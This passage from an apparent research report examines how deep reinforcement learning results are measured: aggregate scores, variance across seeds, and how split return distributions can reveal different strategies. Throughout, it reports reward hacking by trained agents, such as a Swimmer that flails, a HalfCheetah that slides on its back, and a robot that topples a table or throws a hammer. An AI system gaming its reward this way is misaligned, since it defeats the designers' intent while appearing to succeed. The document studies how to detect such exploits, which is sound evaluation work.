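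An alternative version of the chart, in an appendix, makes high outliers even harder to see. Its horizontal axis gives each range of scores a width proportional to the number of runs in it. This makes the crowded middle easier to read but squeezes the top end, where there are few runs.

Pooling also discards which game each score came from. If ten of the 260 runs score above 10, the curve's value at 10 is 0.038, whether those are one odd run in each of ten games or all ten runs of a single game where such scores are ordinary. Only the first case would suggest that some runs had found something the others had missed.

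Combining scores across games also changes what the IQM means. Over 260 scores, it drops the 65 lowest and the 65 highest, which tend to come from particular games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which uses both the IQM and a profile on Atari 100k, names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games easy enough to produce very high normalized scores. Every run on such a game may be dropped, whether or not it was unusual for that game. A run that scores 0.5 on a hard game where the other nine score 0.05 may well fall in the middle half and count in full.

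Suppose that all 260 runs would normally score 1, and that an algorithm finds an exploit worth 10 in every run on six of the 26 games. The IQM drops the 65 highest scores, which include all 60 from the exploit, so it stays at 1 while the mean rises to about 3.1. Real scores differ from game to game, and the 60 high scores would push some scores from the top quarter into the middle half, so the IQM would rise somewhat. Still, an algorithm could exploit almost a quarter of a benchmark's games with little effect on its IQM.

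The same thing happened at the low end in a published comparison. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, compares several methods on simulated mazes. One version of its method collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and on one of those mazes the standard deviation was larger than the mean. This version ranked second by IQM and fifth by median. The median in such comparisons is the median of the task averages, and the collapsed runs lowered the averages for their mazes. The IQM is calculated from individual runs, and the collapsed ones were trimmed. The appendix of *SUN* explains the disagreement and gives the scores for each maze, which readers need in order to find out about the collapses.

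Agarwal and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the measure. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* warns that "Aggregates can hide more than they show", and its examples concern which algorithm appears best. Agarwal and colleagues published all their individual scores and urged other researchers to do the same, so anyone can plot the 100 runs on one game separately and look for a second peak. The scores can't show what the agents in that peak were doing, but they indicate which runs to replay.

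### Percentiles in place of scores

In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jordan, Chandak and colleagues dealt with extreme scores before averaging them. They wanted to know which algorithms work well on many tasks without tuning, so each run drew its learning rate and other settings at random from fixed ranges. A run's score was its average return over all of training, so an exploit found late would raise it only a little.

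The method puts tasks on a common scale by replacing each score with a performance percentile, the share of a reference algorithm's runs that score no higher. If the example's ten runs serve as their own reference, the nine ordinary runs get 0.9 and the exploit-finding run gets 1.0. The 9-point difference shrinks to 0.1, and would be just as small if the exploit had earned 1,000. In the full method, the reference is a weighted mixture of all the algorithms in the comparison. The weights come from a two-player game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the task and reference that make it look worst. This prevents an algorithm from gaining rank through overrepresented tasks.

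Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In a smaller test with four algorithms, their most conservative confidence intervals never missed the true value, but could separate only a third of the algorithm pairs even with 10,000 runs. Bootstrap intervals separated most pairs with far fewer runs, but with ten runs per task they missed the true value in 11% of the experiments, when the target was 5%. Jordan and colleagues recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per algorithm and task. Agarwal and colleagues instead considered researchers who have already tuned their algorithms and can do only a handful of runs.

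Among these runs, the best from every algorithm were close to optimal. The algorithms differed mainly in how often they reached that level and how often training diverged, a pattern that averages would have concealed. The paper mentions "lucky runs" as one reason a distribution of scores can have an odd shape.

They suggested reporting results by plotting the full distribution for each algorithm on each task, with runs ordered from lowest to highest. In the example, this curve is flat at 1 for the first nine tenths of the runs and then jumps to 10. Since every task has its own plot, the other 25 games can't dilute the jump, and a reader knows which game to check for its cause.

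## Where the critiques did describe behavior

The methods in the last two sections use only scores. Some researchers who criticized these benchmarks, or trained agents on them, also watched the agents move. Their descriptions are usually only a sentence or a paragraph in a long paper, but they show that by 2017 researchers knew a respectable return could come from the wrong behavior.

One such remark predates the critiques. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) noted in a figure caption that a hopper or a walker could score −1 without any forward speed, and took that score as a sign that the policy had learned to stand in balance but not to walk. (Its scores were on a different scale from the returns quoted above.) The researchers could infer this behavior from the score because they knew what a policy would score by standing still.

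### A standing Hopper and a flailing Swimmer

Henderson and colleagues describe behavior when they discuss how the choice of environment affects a comparison of algorithms. They trained four algorithms on four bodies, with five runs each, and the ranking changed from body to body. DDPG had the highest average return on the HalfCheetah, at 5,037, but the lowest on the Hopper, at 1,632 compared with 2,965 for TRPO.

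"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" attributes the Hopper result to how DDPG explores, by adding noise to its actions. On an unstable body, the noise can cause a fall, which ends the episode. Many exploratory attempts therefore fail, and the algorithm has trouble estimating the return from an action. A policy that only stays upright for all 1,000 steps avoids these failures and collects about 1,000 in survival bonuses. The paper calls this a local optimum and says that DDPG "does exactly this".

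Their evidence is the learning curve, not a video, and the numbers only partly fit the explanation. Five runs that all stood still would average about 1,000, so at least one must also have moved forward. The 95% interval for the average is 607 to 2,370, which suggests that the five runs ended quite differently.

Henderson and colleagues linked to video replays of a Swimmer that curls up and flails for a return of about 130. The learning curve of such a run rises as if training had succeeded, but the replays showed otherwise. They concluded that papers should include "demonstrations of the learned policy in action" as well as returns.

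They don't report which algorithm's policies curled up. PPO averaged 107 on the Swimmer, with an interval of 101 to 118, a little below the return of 130 for flailing. TRPO averaged 214, with an interval of 141 to 287. Two hypothetical sets of five runs show how different behavior could produce figures close to TRPO's. If three runs flailed at 130 and two swam at 340, the average would be 214, with a bootstrap interval of 130 to 298. Five returns spread evenly from 100 to 328 would give the same average and an interval of roughly 143 to 285. Most runs clearly got stuck only in the first set.

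In their closing recommendations, Henderson and colleagues do not repeat the advice to show policies in action, so a researcher could follow all the recommendations even with a Swimmer that curls up in every run. They ask researchers to tune baseline algorithms until they match their published results, to run many trials with different seeds, and to test differences for significance. They call full reporting of settings, implementation details and evaluation methods the most important step toward reproducibility. They also suggest that researchers name the practical settings in which a new method would be useful.

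### Thresholds that the wrong behavior can reach

Mania and colleagues rejected two Humanoid thresholds, and the higher one, 5,280, is only about 280 points above the return for standing still. With the reward weights given earlier, those 280 points correspond to an average speed of about 0.22 meters per second, before the penalties for torque and contact. The threshold of 6,000 that they used instead requires about 0.8 meters per second, and their best policy, with a return of 11,600, must have averaged more than 5.

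They also explained that the bonus leads to standing still because a policy learning to walk falls often, and each fall forfeits the bonus for the rest of the episode. Early attempts at walking therefore score lower than standing still. They guessed that the designers had added the bonus to help stochastic policies, which choose actions partly at random and so keep moving. The policies they trained themselves were deterministic and could stand still indefinitely.

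A Swimmer threshold raises a similar suspicion. Mania and colleagues took the threshold, a return of 128.25, from a comparison of evolution strategies with TRPO in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). TRPO needed 4.59 million steps to reach it and evolution strategies needed 1.39 million, a ratio of 0.30. Salimans and colleagues report the same ratio for matching all the progress TRPO made in 5 million steps, so the threshold is almost certainly TRPO's average return at the end of training. It is also within two points of what Henderson and colleagues say a flailing Swimmer earns.

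The table puts it next to other Swimmer returns. ARS (augmented random search) is the method that Mania and colleagues introduced.

| Swimmer result | Return | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, average of five runs | 107 | Henderson and colleagues |
| PPO after 1 million steps, read from a published chart | about 110 | Mania and colleagues |
| TRPO after 1 million steps, read from the same chart | about 120 | Mania and colleagues |
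| TRPO after about 5 million steps, used as a threshold | 128.25 | Mania and colleagues |
| Curling up and flailing | about 130 | Henderson and colleagues |
| TRPO, average of five runs | 214 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Best result with ARS | 365 | Mania and colleagues |

Several results lie between 107 and 130, about a third of the return possible on Swimmer. Such returns would be expected if many runs had settled into flailing, but they don't prove it. The threshold is an average over six seeds and could combine poor runs with good ones. A policy can also pass through 128 while it is still improving, as ARS did when it reached that return after 60,000 steps and soon exceeded 300. Only replays could show whether the TRPO policies swam.

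### Different gaits from the same settings

Three research groups noticed that the Humanoid can learn quite different ways of moving.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy network's weights. It runs an episode with each altered copy and shifts the weights toward the copies with higher returns. Some of the resulting Humanoids walked sideways or backwards. These gaits reached between 70% and 100% of the best achievable return, so scores alone probably couldn't distinguish some of them from the ordinary gait. They probably scored well because the reward counts progress in one direction and ignores which way the body faces. Whether walking backwards is an exploit depends on whether the designers wanted a humanlike walk or only movement in the right direction.

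Salimans and colleagues never saw unusual gaits with TRPO, and took this as a sign that it explores differently from evolution strategies. They don't say how many TRPO runs on the Humanoid they examined, so it's hard to judge how strong the contrast is. A gait that appears occasionally could easily be missing from a handful of runs.

The most useful description for this report's question comes from Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained three simulated bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and uneven ground, and rewarded mainly forward progress. The skills of the Planar Walker, a two-legged body confined to a vertical plane, were robust across seeds. The four-legged body's behavior varied only a little, while the Humanoid's differed significantly between seeds with the same settings.

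Heess and colleagues divided the Humanoid's variations into two kinds. Those that came with differences in learning speed or final performance suggested local optima, and the rest suggested alternative solutions to the same task. A researcher who had only the returns might detect the first kind but could not detect the second.

They attribute the diversity mainly to the complexity of the body. The Humanoid has 28 degrees of freedom, compared with 9 for the Planar Walker, so it has more ways to move forward or get stuck. The rewards may also have contributed. The Planar Walker loses reward when the height or angle of its torso leaves a set range, which rules out many odd postures. The Humanoid receives a bonus for not falling, and its episodes end when its head gets too close to its feet or, in another version, to the ground. These rules still allow many ways of moving upright.

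Heess and colleagues expected varied terrain to widen the performance gap between good and bad solutions, because a strange gait that works on flat ground may fail at a hurdle. If they are right, returns would be better evidence of strategy on a varied course than on a flat one. But in their Humanoid results, some differences in behavior came with no difference in performance, even on the obstacle courses.

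Mania and colleagues had by far the most runs. Their method, ARS, uses a policy that multiplies the observation by a single matrix, and it needs so little computing that they could train 100 seeds on each of six tasks. The seeds that failed to reach high returns either needed more training or led to local optima. On the Humanoid, the slower seeds produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

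The paper also reports how long training took to reach a return of 6,000 on a 48-processor machine. A quarter of the seeds needed at most 13 minutes, half at most 21 and three quarters at most 45. The odd gaits presumably came from the slow end of this range, but the paper doesn't list returns or times by gait, so readers can't tell whether a policy that hopped on one leg ended with a lower return or just took longer to train.

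Mania, Guy and Recht concluded from the gaits that researchers should use many seeds, because a few cannot show how well an algorithm finds good solutions, and that a policy as simple as a matrix can produce diverse behavior. They end by recommending simple baselines, large numbers of seeds, and separate versions of a task for tuning and testing. They also caution that an algorithm may look better in simulation because it exploits peculiarities of the simulator. This comes close to the concern about exploits, but they don't propose recording what each policy does. The abstract of the later conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), calls the usual assessment of performance on these benchmarks optimistic.

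### Examples without a total

Irpan's essay contains more descriptions of behavior than any of these papers. The HalfCheetah that slides on its back came from an implementation of Normalized Advantage Functions, an algorithm he spent six weeks reproducing. He also describes a robot meant to lift a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and one policy learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

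Other examples came from conversations and talks. A simulated arm had to reach a point above a table, but the designer had defined the point relative to the table and hadn't fixed the table in place. The policy slammed the table until it fell over, and the target landed by chance beside the arm. Another researcher wanted a robot hand to hammer in a nail. The hand punched the nail in, so the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the retrained policy threw the hammer at the nail. Irpan notes that these accounts are secondhand and that he hasn't seen videos of them. They convincingly illustrate what a flawed reward can produce, but they don't show whether a second seed would have led to the same exploit.

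One of his published examples compares behavior across seeds. In a 2017 experiment, Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag and repeated the training with five seeds. Agents that had trained together moved toward each other and shot, but agents paired from different runs did not. The runs differed only in the seed, so each agent had apparently adapted to its own partner's habits. Swapping partners can reveal such a difference without anyone describing the strategies in advance, but it works only for tasks with multiple agents.

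Irpan gives a count for a much simpler task, in which a policy applies torque to balance a pendulum upright. Seven of his ten runs worked, but success can cover more than one behavior. He also shows a policy that "mostly works", which holds the pendulum still at an angle with just enough torque to offset gravity. The count doesn't show how many runs, if any, ended that way.

The other authors also reported numbers, but for something other than strategies.

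| Source | Behavior described | Numbers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Flailing Swimmer, Hopper that only stays upright | Average returns and intervals over five runs |
| Salimans and colleagues | Humanoids that walk sideways or backwards | Range of final performance |
| Heess and colleagues | Varied Humanoid gaits | Average returns |
| Mania and colleagues | Humanoids that hop on one leg, walk backwards or swirl | Percentiles of return and training time over 100 runs |
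| Irpan | Sliding HalfCheetah, tipped block, thrown hammer | Successful runs on one task |

Neither the essay nor the main text of any of the papers gives the number of runs that used each strategy. Several of these researchers published videos, which prove that a behavior can occur. But researchers choose which policies to show, so a video of one backward walker doesn't show whether one run in a hundred walked backward or thirty did.

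Mania and colleagues came closest to counting gaits. They mention that others had already observed multiple Humanoid gaits and claim that their own evaluation "better emphasizes their prevalence", but they don't give a figure for that prevalence. They had already trained the 100 policies, so they only needed to replay them and sort them, by eye or with one of the classification methods described later, to get a frequency for each gait.

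## Reasons the return became the unit of measurement

Mania and colleagues published returns without a count of gaits, which was not unusual. Papers from 2017 to 2021 mostly use the return without defending it against alternatives, so some of the reasons have to be inferred. Five explanations seem plausible, some of them nearly stated in the papers and others based on guesswork.

### The reward defines the task

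Henderson and colleagues open with a definition of reinforcement learning in which a good policy is one that collects a lot of reward. The mathematical object behind this definition is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it as a list of five items: the possible states, the possible actions, the distribution of starting states, the reward function, and the rules by which an action leads from one state to the next. None of these items represents what the designer wanted, and an optimal policy is defined as one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

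Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, called the assumption behind this view the reward hypothesis. It is the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Someone who accepts it has little reason to look for a second measure of success. But the hypothesis implies only that a suitable reward exists for any goal. A particular reward, such as forward speed minus a control cost, can still fail to capture what its designer had in mind, and exploits come from that mismatch.

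The definition is published, but that it led researchers to report only returns is an inference. Henderson and colleagues contrasted the Swimmer's return with "the desired behaviour", so they evidently had a standard of success besides the reward.

The scores in papers also differ from the quantity in the definition. Castro points out that agents usually train on discounted rewards, while papers report the undiscounted sum. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value in training, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Both count in full in the score. Many Atari agents also train on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so they can't distinguish an event worth 1,000 points from one worth a single point. A researcher who followed the definition strictly would report the discounted, clipped sum. Castro thinks the undiscounted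 score may be a sensible test, but wants papers to state the discount factors used in training and evaluation. The definition made a sum of rewards seem natural, but researchers still had to choose which sum to report.

### Researchers wanted a ranking

The best-documented explanation is that researchers were asking which algorithm is better. Agarwal and colleagues begin by observing that the field judges progress by aggregate performance on a varied set of tasks. They then assume M tasks with N runs each, where every run provides "a scalar, normalized score", and all their methods operate on these scores. According to a footnote, the score is often the average undiscounted return. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a shared collection of experimental data, also starts from the premise that research in this field depends on comparing new methods with baselines.

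To rank algorithms, researchers need quantities they can order, and descriptions of behavior have no inherent order. If an algorithm produces an agent that runs upright in six training runs and slides on its back in four, researchers can't say whether it is better than another algorithm until they decide how much worse sliding is than running. The reward function already contains that decision, and everyone who uses the benchmark has accepted it in advance.

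*Position* surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, excluding purely theoretical ones. Of these, 131 compared performance on benchmarks and only 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works, so at least 38 must have done both. The papers came after the main critiques, so the survey shows that the habit persisted but not how it began.

Publishing may have reinforced the habit of measuring only returns. Agarwal and colleagues worried that researchers have little incentive to evaluate carefully, because careful evaluation leads to more modest claims. They hoped that reviewers and conferences would demand it. They mentioned that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist asks whether a paper reports error bars, but an author can answer yes by reporting them for returns alone.

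A ranking requires one number per run, but that number doesn't have to be the return. *Position* defines performance as whatever metric the user specifies, and then uses the return of the final policy. According to one of its footnotes, the number of runs a comparison needs depends mainly on how close the algorithms are on the metric, whatever the metric represents. A researcher could, for example, rank algorithms on HalfCheetah by the share of time the robot spends on its feet. Wanting a ranking therefore explains why researchers used a single number, but it explains why they chose the return only if they also believed that the reward defined the task.

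### Returns are free and descriptions are not

Training software already computes every reward, so recording the return takes one addition per step. Describing behavior takes more work, because researchers have to save the policies, replay them, watch them and agree on names for what they see. This difference in effort may be why the critiques used returns, but this is an inference, since none of them gives it as a reason.

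Storage can't have been much of an obstacle for simulated robots. The default policy network that Henderson and colleagues used with PPO has two hidden layers of 64 units. For the HalfCheetah robot, that comes to about 5,700 weights, or 23 kilobytes. Watching the policies takes more effort, and how much depends on the project. Watching one 50-second episode from each of 100 HalfCheetah policies takes 83 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues had 18,200 Atari runs, and watching one episode of each would take about 1,500 hours, or 38 working weeks, at an assumed five minutes per episode.

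The harder problem with measuring strategies is probably finding a vocabulary that works across tasks, because a label like "slides on its back" means nothing in Breakout. Returns are easier to compare, although their scales differ. Henderson and colleagues mention a task in which a Humanoid has to stand up and returns can reach the millions, and Atari researchers have to rescale their scores before averaging them. The rescaled scores from 26 games can then be plotted on one axis. *Open RL Benchmark* calls for consistent metrics across the field, and it's hard to see how descriptions of gaits could provide them.

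The cost of computing weakens this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Saving the final policies and a few recorded episodes would add very little to the cost of that training. Agarwal's team released its individual scores for further statistical analysis, which suggests that it expected readers to want scores.

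Researchers can also measure some aspects of behavior without watching the policy. The HalfCheetah's observation includes the angle of its body, so a few lines of code could record the average angle of each trained policy. The work required may explain why nobody wrote a description of every run, but not why papers left out numbers like this one.

### Statistics from other fields

The critiques took many of their tools from other fields. Henderson and colleagues note that the bootstrap is popular in A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. They write that "we can borrow some ideas from this field". Agarwal and colleagues adapted the performance profile from research on optimization software, and the conditional value at risk came from finance. In their usual forms, these tools take one outcome for each visitor, test problem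 or investment.

Comparison methods borrowed from optimization can miss differences between reinforcement learning policies, because two policies with the same return may use different strategies. Comparing optimization programs by speed alone makes sense when they reach the same answer by finding the same minimum of a function.

The researchers openly describe borrowing statistical methods from other fields, but this borrowing is the weakest of the five explanations for why they ignored strategies. They most likely already had returns and then looked for methods suited to analyzing them. They also borrowed selectively. Henderson and colleagues warned that some corrected tests from supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) rest on assumptions that may not hold for reinforcement learning, and Agarwal and colleagues followed statisticians in other sciences who advise against significance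 tests.

Statistics also has methods for comparing categories. A/B tests often compare a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a visitor clicked. Fisher's exact test, which dates from the 1930s, compares counts directly. In the earlier example, two algorithms have identical returns, but the HalfCheetah slides on its back in none of the first algorithm's ten runs and in four of the second's. Fisher's test gives p = 0.087 for this difference. With the same proportions in 20 runs per algorithm, it gives p = 0.003.

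### The fault researchers feared

Researchers may also have used returns because returns reveal the fault that worried them. A run that fails to learn has a low score, so they could detect it without watching the agent. The clearest evidence comes from *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, in which Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tried to find out why runs differ so much and to reduce the difference.

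Bjorck and colleagues studied agents that control simulated bodies from images instead of joint measurements. From a standard set of tasks, they picked the five on which the scores of DRQv2, a leading agent related to DDPG, varied most relative to their average. They trained it on each task with 40 seeds. When the task was to make a two-legged walker walk, several runs had learned nothing after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never recovered. The other runs ended with fairly similar scores. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that runs which "completely fail to learn" were an important source of the variance.

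They then tested possible causes one at a time:

- To test the starting conditions, they trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experiences but no other source of randomness. The scores within a pair were barely correlated, so a start that led to success once was hardly more likely to do so again. (The Breakout experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues had pointed the other way, but with few runs.)
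- To see whether the tasks punished small mistakes, they replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones. Its score declined gradually.
- They gave the image-processing layers a head start with weights from a successful run, and the spread between runs stayed large.

They traced the failures to the last step of the policy network, which passes each output through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this function, which is 1 minus the square of the output. At an output of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, and at 0.999 it is about 0.002, so a network with extreme outputs hardly learns. The runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped, but in the failed runs the actions stayed near full strength throughout training. Irpan's robot arm, which never stopped spinning, may have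 failed in a similar way.

Bjorck and colleagues combined three changes. They rescaled the features in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length, penalized large outputs before the tanh step, and gave the image layers extra training early on. The table shows the results over 40 seeds, with a maximum possible score of 1,000.

| Task | Original average | Original standard deviation | Modified average | Modified standard deviation |
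|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 769 | 350 | 964 | 6 |
| Hopper, hop | 176 | 90 | 231 | 41 |
| Reacher, hard | 678 | 167 | 893 | 120 |
| Finger, turn hard | 279 | 221 | 654 | 183 |
| Acrobot, swing up | 122 | 76 | 228 | 59 |

The original walker figures are consistent with a few runs failing completely. If successful runs ended near 964 and failed ones near 140, a failure rate of about 24% would produce both the average of 769 and the standard deviation of 350. On a wider set of 21 tasks, the changes cut the average standard deviation by more than half. Two further changes, aimed at tasks with rare rewards, brought the total reduction to more than threefold. On two of the 21 tasks, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged robot, the agent with the three changes scored worse than the original.

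The paper says explicitly that failed runs are a concern. But it covers only one agent and one set of tasks, and it appeared at the end of the period, so it can't have shaped the critiques of 2017 and 2018. The evidence that others shared this concern is less direct. For example, the risk measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2019 cover only the worst runs.

Bjorck and colleagues also needed more than returns. They identified the failed runs by their returns, but diagnosed them using internal measurements of training and the average size of the agent's actions, which is a crude description of behavior but easy to record. They used action size to explain failures and did not compare how the successful walkers moved. The 40 modified walkers scored almost the same, with a standard deviation of 6, but they could still have had different gaits.

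### When a reproducible return is enough

The best defense of these researchers is that the return was the right measure for their question. A learning algorithm is meant to find a policy that scores well on a given reward function. If a high-scoring policy behaves strangely, the fault lies with whoever wrote the reward function, not with the algorithm. The reward function is also fixed before training, whereas a researcher who chose criteria for good behavior after watching videos of the trained agents could unintentionally favor their own method. Bjorck and colleagues also showed that differences in return can lead researchers to a fault they can fix.

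The best objection to measuring returns is that if agents can exploit the reward, a reproducible return may only mean that the exploit is reproducible. Suppose that seven of ten runs teach a robot to walk properly and score 800, while three exploit a flaw in the simulator and score 950. The average is 845 and the standard deviation is about 72. A researcher then makes training more stable, and all ten runs find the exploit, so none of the robots walks properly. Yet the average rises to 950, the standard deviation falls to zero, and the interquartile mean and the average of the worst runs also improve. These numbers would support a claim that the new version is both better and more reliable.

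Bjorck and colleagues were aware of a simpler version of this problem. They point out that making the policy worse is an easy but not particularly desirable way to lower the variance. Spectral normalization, one fix they tried, reduced the average standard deviation on the five tasks from 181 to 105 but also reduced the average score from 405 to 279. They could catch this by looking at the average score. The same check would fail in the walking robot example because the average score goes up.

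Whether returns are sufficient evidence depends on what a paper concludes. They can show that TRPO maximizes the Swimmer's reward better than DDPG, even if every policy flails, but not that TRPO has learned to swim or would work well on a real robot. Henderson and colleagues describe benchmark environments as proxies for real-world applications. If benchmarks serve that purpose, this limitation applies to much of the literature, including their own tables. They also warned that researchers may report misleading results if they don't understand what returns indicate.

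### Criticism of benchmark-centered research

Other researchers have criticized the field's dependence on benchmarks for different reasons. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues asked whether PPO and TRPO work as their theory suggests. Both algorithms repeatedly estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the return. Standard implementations use about 2,000 steps of experience for each estimate. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with one from ten million steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was poor, especially on the Humanoid task and late in training, and sometimes it was zero or negative, but the agents kept improving.

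Other parts of the theory also matched practice poorly. Both algorithms train a second network to predict future returns, which should make the gradient estimates less noisy. That network's predictions were off by about 50% on a two-legged walking task. Late in training, PPO's updates often pointed toward lower returns even though they improved the substitute objective that PPO maximizes.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the field needed to move beyond "benchmark-centric" evaluation, since a rising learning curve doesn't show that an algorithm works for the reason its inventors gave. But their evidence was about the internal workings of training. They judged gradients and objectives by whether these led to more reward, and did not examine how the trained agents moved.

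*Position* (2024) similarly argues that benchmarks can show that an algorithm worked "but not why". It recommends "scientific testing", which means controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. One of its examples uses a small maze with four rooms and two goals. The nearer goal is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 5, and the farther one is 17 steps away and gives a reward of 10. The researchers ran several exploration methods 100 times each. They measured the return from the usual starting point, and also how close each agent came to the best achievable result from every position in the maze. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved its policy across much more of the maze.

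This second measure captures something the usual return leaves out, but it still consists of expected rewards. The maze would also have been ideal for counting strategies, because a run can settle on the near goal or the far one. The published curves average over the 100 runs, so a reader can't tell how many settled on each.

*Can we hop in general?* (2024) uses the Hopper to examine what benchmarks represent, and concludes that researchers have yet to work this out properly. The answer affects how to judge a Hopper policy that only stands still. Such a policy fails if the task represents locomotion, but if the task is just a hard optimization problem, the policy is a mediocre solution like any other and its return describes it adequately.

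The most recent of these criticisms is a 2025 paper by Castro, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. He argues that the field has put demonstrating performance ahead of understanding. He compares DQN, the best-known early Atari agent, with a successor called Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, and finds that their ranking by interquartile mean depends on the subset. He recommends paying less attention to aggregate scores and analyzing each game separately, for instance by asking which games a new method improves and what, if anything, they have in common. This would also make an unusual group of runs easier to notice.

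He also gives reward hacking as a reason to prefer benchmarks that researchers did not design. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so their scoring doesn't reflect the habits or mistakes of reinforcement learning researchers. Using these games removes one source of faulty rewards but can't rule out exploits. The 2016 article he cites on reward hacking is about the boat-racing agent, whose game was also made for human players.

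Castro wants researchers to report as many signals as they can about how a method behaves. He lists confidence intervals, p-values and full distributions of returns.

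## What a split in returns can mean

A full distribution of returns, which Castro asks for, can show that the runs of one algorithm fall into two groups. The groups may reflect two strategies, and a small group with unusually high returns may reflect an exploit, but a split can also have other causes. Runs that use different strategies also don't always form visibly separate groups.

### When two groups make two peaks

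Suppose that a share q of an algorithm's runs learn strategy B and the rest learn strategy A. The returns from each strategy follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation s, and the two averages are a distance D apart. Statisticians call the combined distribution a mixture. Its variance is

total variance = s² + q(1 − q)D²,

where the first term comes from differences between runs with the same strategy and the second from the difference between the strategies.

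The mixture has two peaks only if D is large enough compared with s. When the groups are equal in size, D must exceed 2s. This is because a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its center and upward beyond that. The point halfway between the groups is D/2 from each center, so the sum of the two curves dips there only if D/2 is larger than s.

Unequal groups need a wider gap, because the larger curve is still falling steeply where the smaller one begins to rise. Solving for the smallest gap at which the combined curve falls and then rises again gives these thresholds:

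| Share of runs in the smaller group | Gap needed for a second peak |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 30% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 4.1 |

In an invented example, HalfCheetah runs with an upright gait average a return of 2,800 with a standard deviation of 300, and runs that exploit a flaw in the simulator average 3,500 with the same standard deviation. The gap is 2.3 standard deviations. If half the runs found the exploit, the returns from a very large sample would have two peaks, but the dip between them would be less than 7% deep. If one run in ten found it, the returns would have a single peak with a slightly longer right tail. The overall standard deviation would rise from 300 to only 366, and a reader could not tell from that number that a tenth of the runs used a different strategy.

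These thresholds assume bell-shaped groups with equal spread. A group whose returns are nearly identical can form a visible spike at a smaller distance from the other group. With few runs, a histogram can also show two peaks by chance. Hartigan's dip test can check visual judgment by measuring the largest difference between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with one peak. A significant result supports the view that there are two groups but does not explain their cause.

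### Five possible causes

The table lists the main explanations for a second peak and the evidence that would help identify each one.

| Cause | Where the group usually lies | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Near the return of an untrained agent | Comparison with an untrained agent |
| Local optimum | Above an untrained agent, below the best runs | Longer training barely changes the return, and replays show a settled behavior |
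| Late learning caught midway | Below the runs that have already learned | Longer training moves runs into the higher group |
| Two legitimate strategies | Anywhere | Replays or measured features such as torso angle |
| Exploit | Anywhere | Replays, and a judgment about what the designers wanted |

A researcher can use returns alone to check for failed runs, by comparing them with an untrained agent's, and for late learning, by training for longer. Local optima are harder to detect from returns, because a Swimmer that curls up and flails has a flat learning curve at a respectable return, and so might one that swims properly but slowly.

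You can't tell an exploit from a legitimate second strategy by its return, because the difference depends on what the designers intended. To test for an exploit, researchers can correct the suspected flaw in the simulator or the reward and evaluate the same policies again. An exploit's return should collapse, while a legitimate gait should keep most of its return. A collapse is evidence of an exploit but not proof, because a legitimate but fragile gait might also fail after a small change in the physics.

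The categories can also overlap, as they do for the HalfCheetah that slides on its back.

Late learning is easy to overlook because the split it causes may be temporary. Language models offer a clear parallel. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with many checkpoints saved during training. They tested whether models from ten seeds at each of five sizes could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. When the ability appeared, it did so abruptly and at a different point in training for each seed. At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds eventually acquired it, so a test midway through training could have found a split that later disappeared. At smaller sizes, some seeds never acquired it, so the split remained at the end of training.

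### Splits in published returns

Two-peaked returns are common enough that several papers use them to criticize the average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Some of the 118 resulting distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some were lopsided with one peak, and some had two peaks. Only about 32% passed the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a sample is consistent with a bell curve. About 95% would have passed if all of them had been bell curves. The test also rejects lopsided distributions with one peak, so the 68% that failed cannot be read as the share with two peaks.

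PPO's returns on pendulum-swingup split clearly, with 30% of the runs failing and forming a peak near 0. The task gives reward only while the pendulum points almost straight up, so a score near 0 almost certainly means the agent hardly ever held it there.

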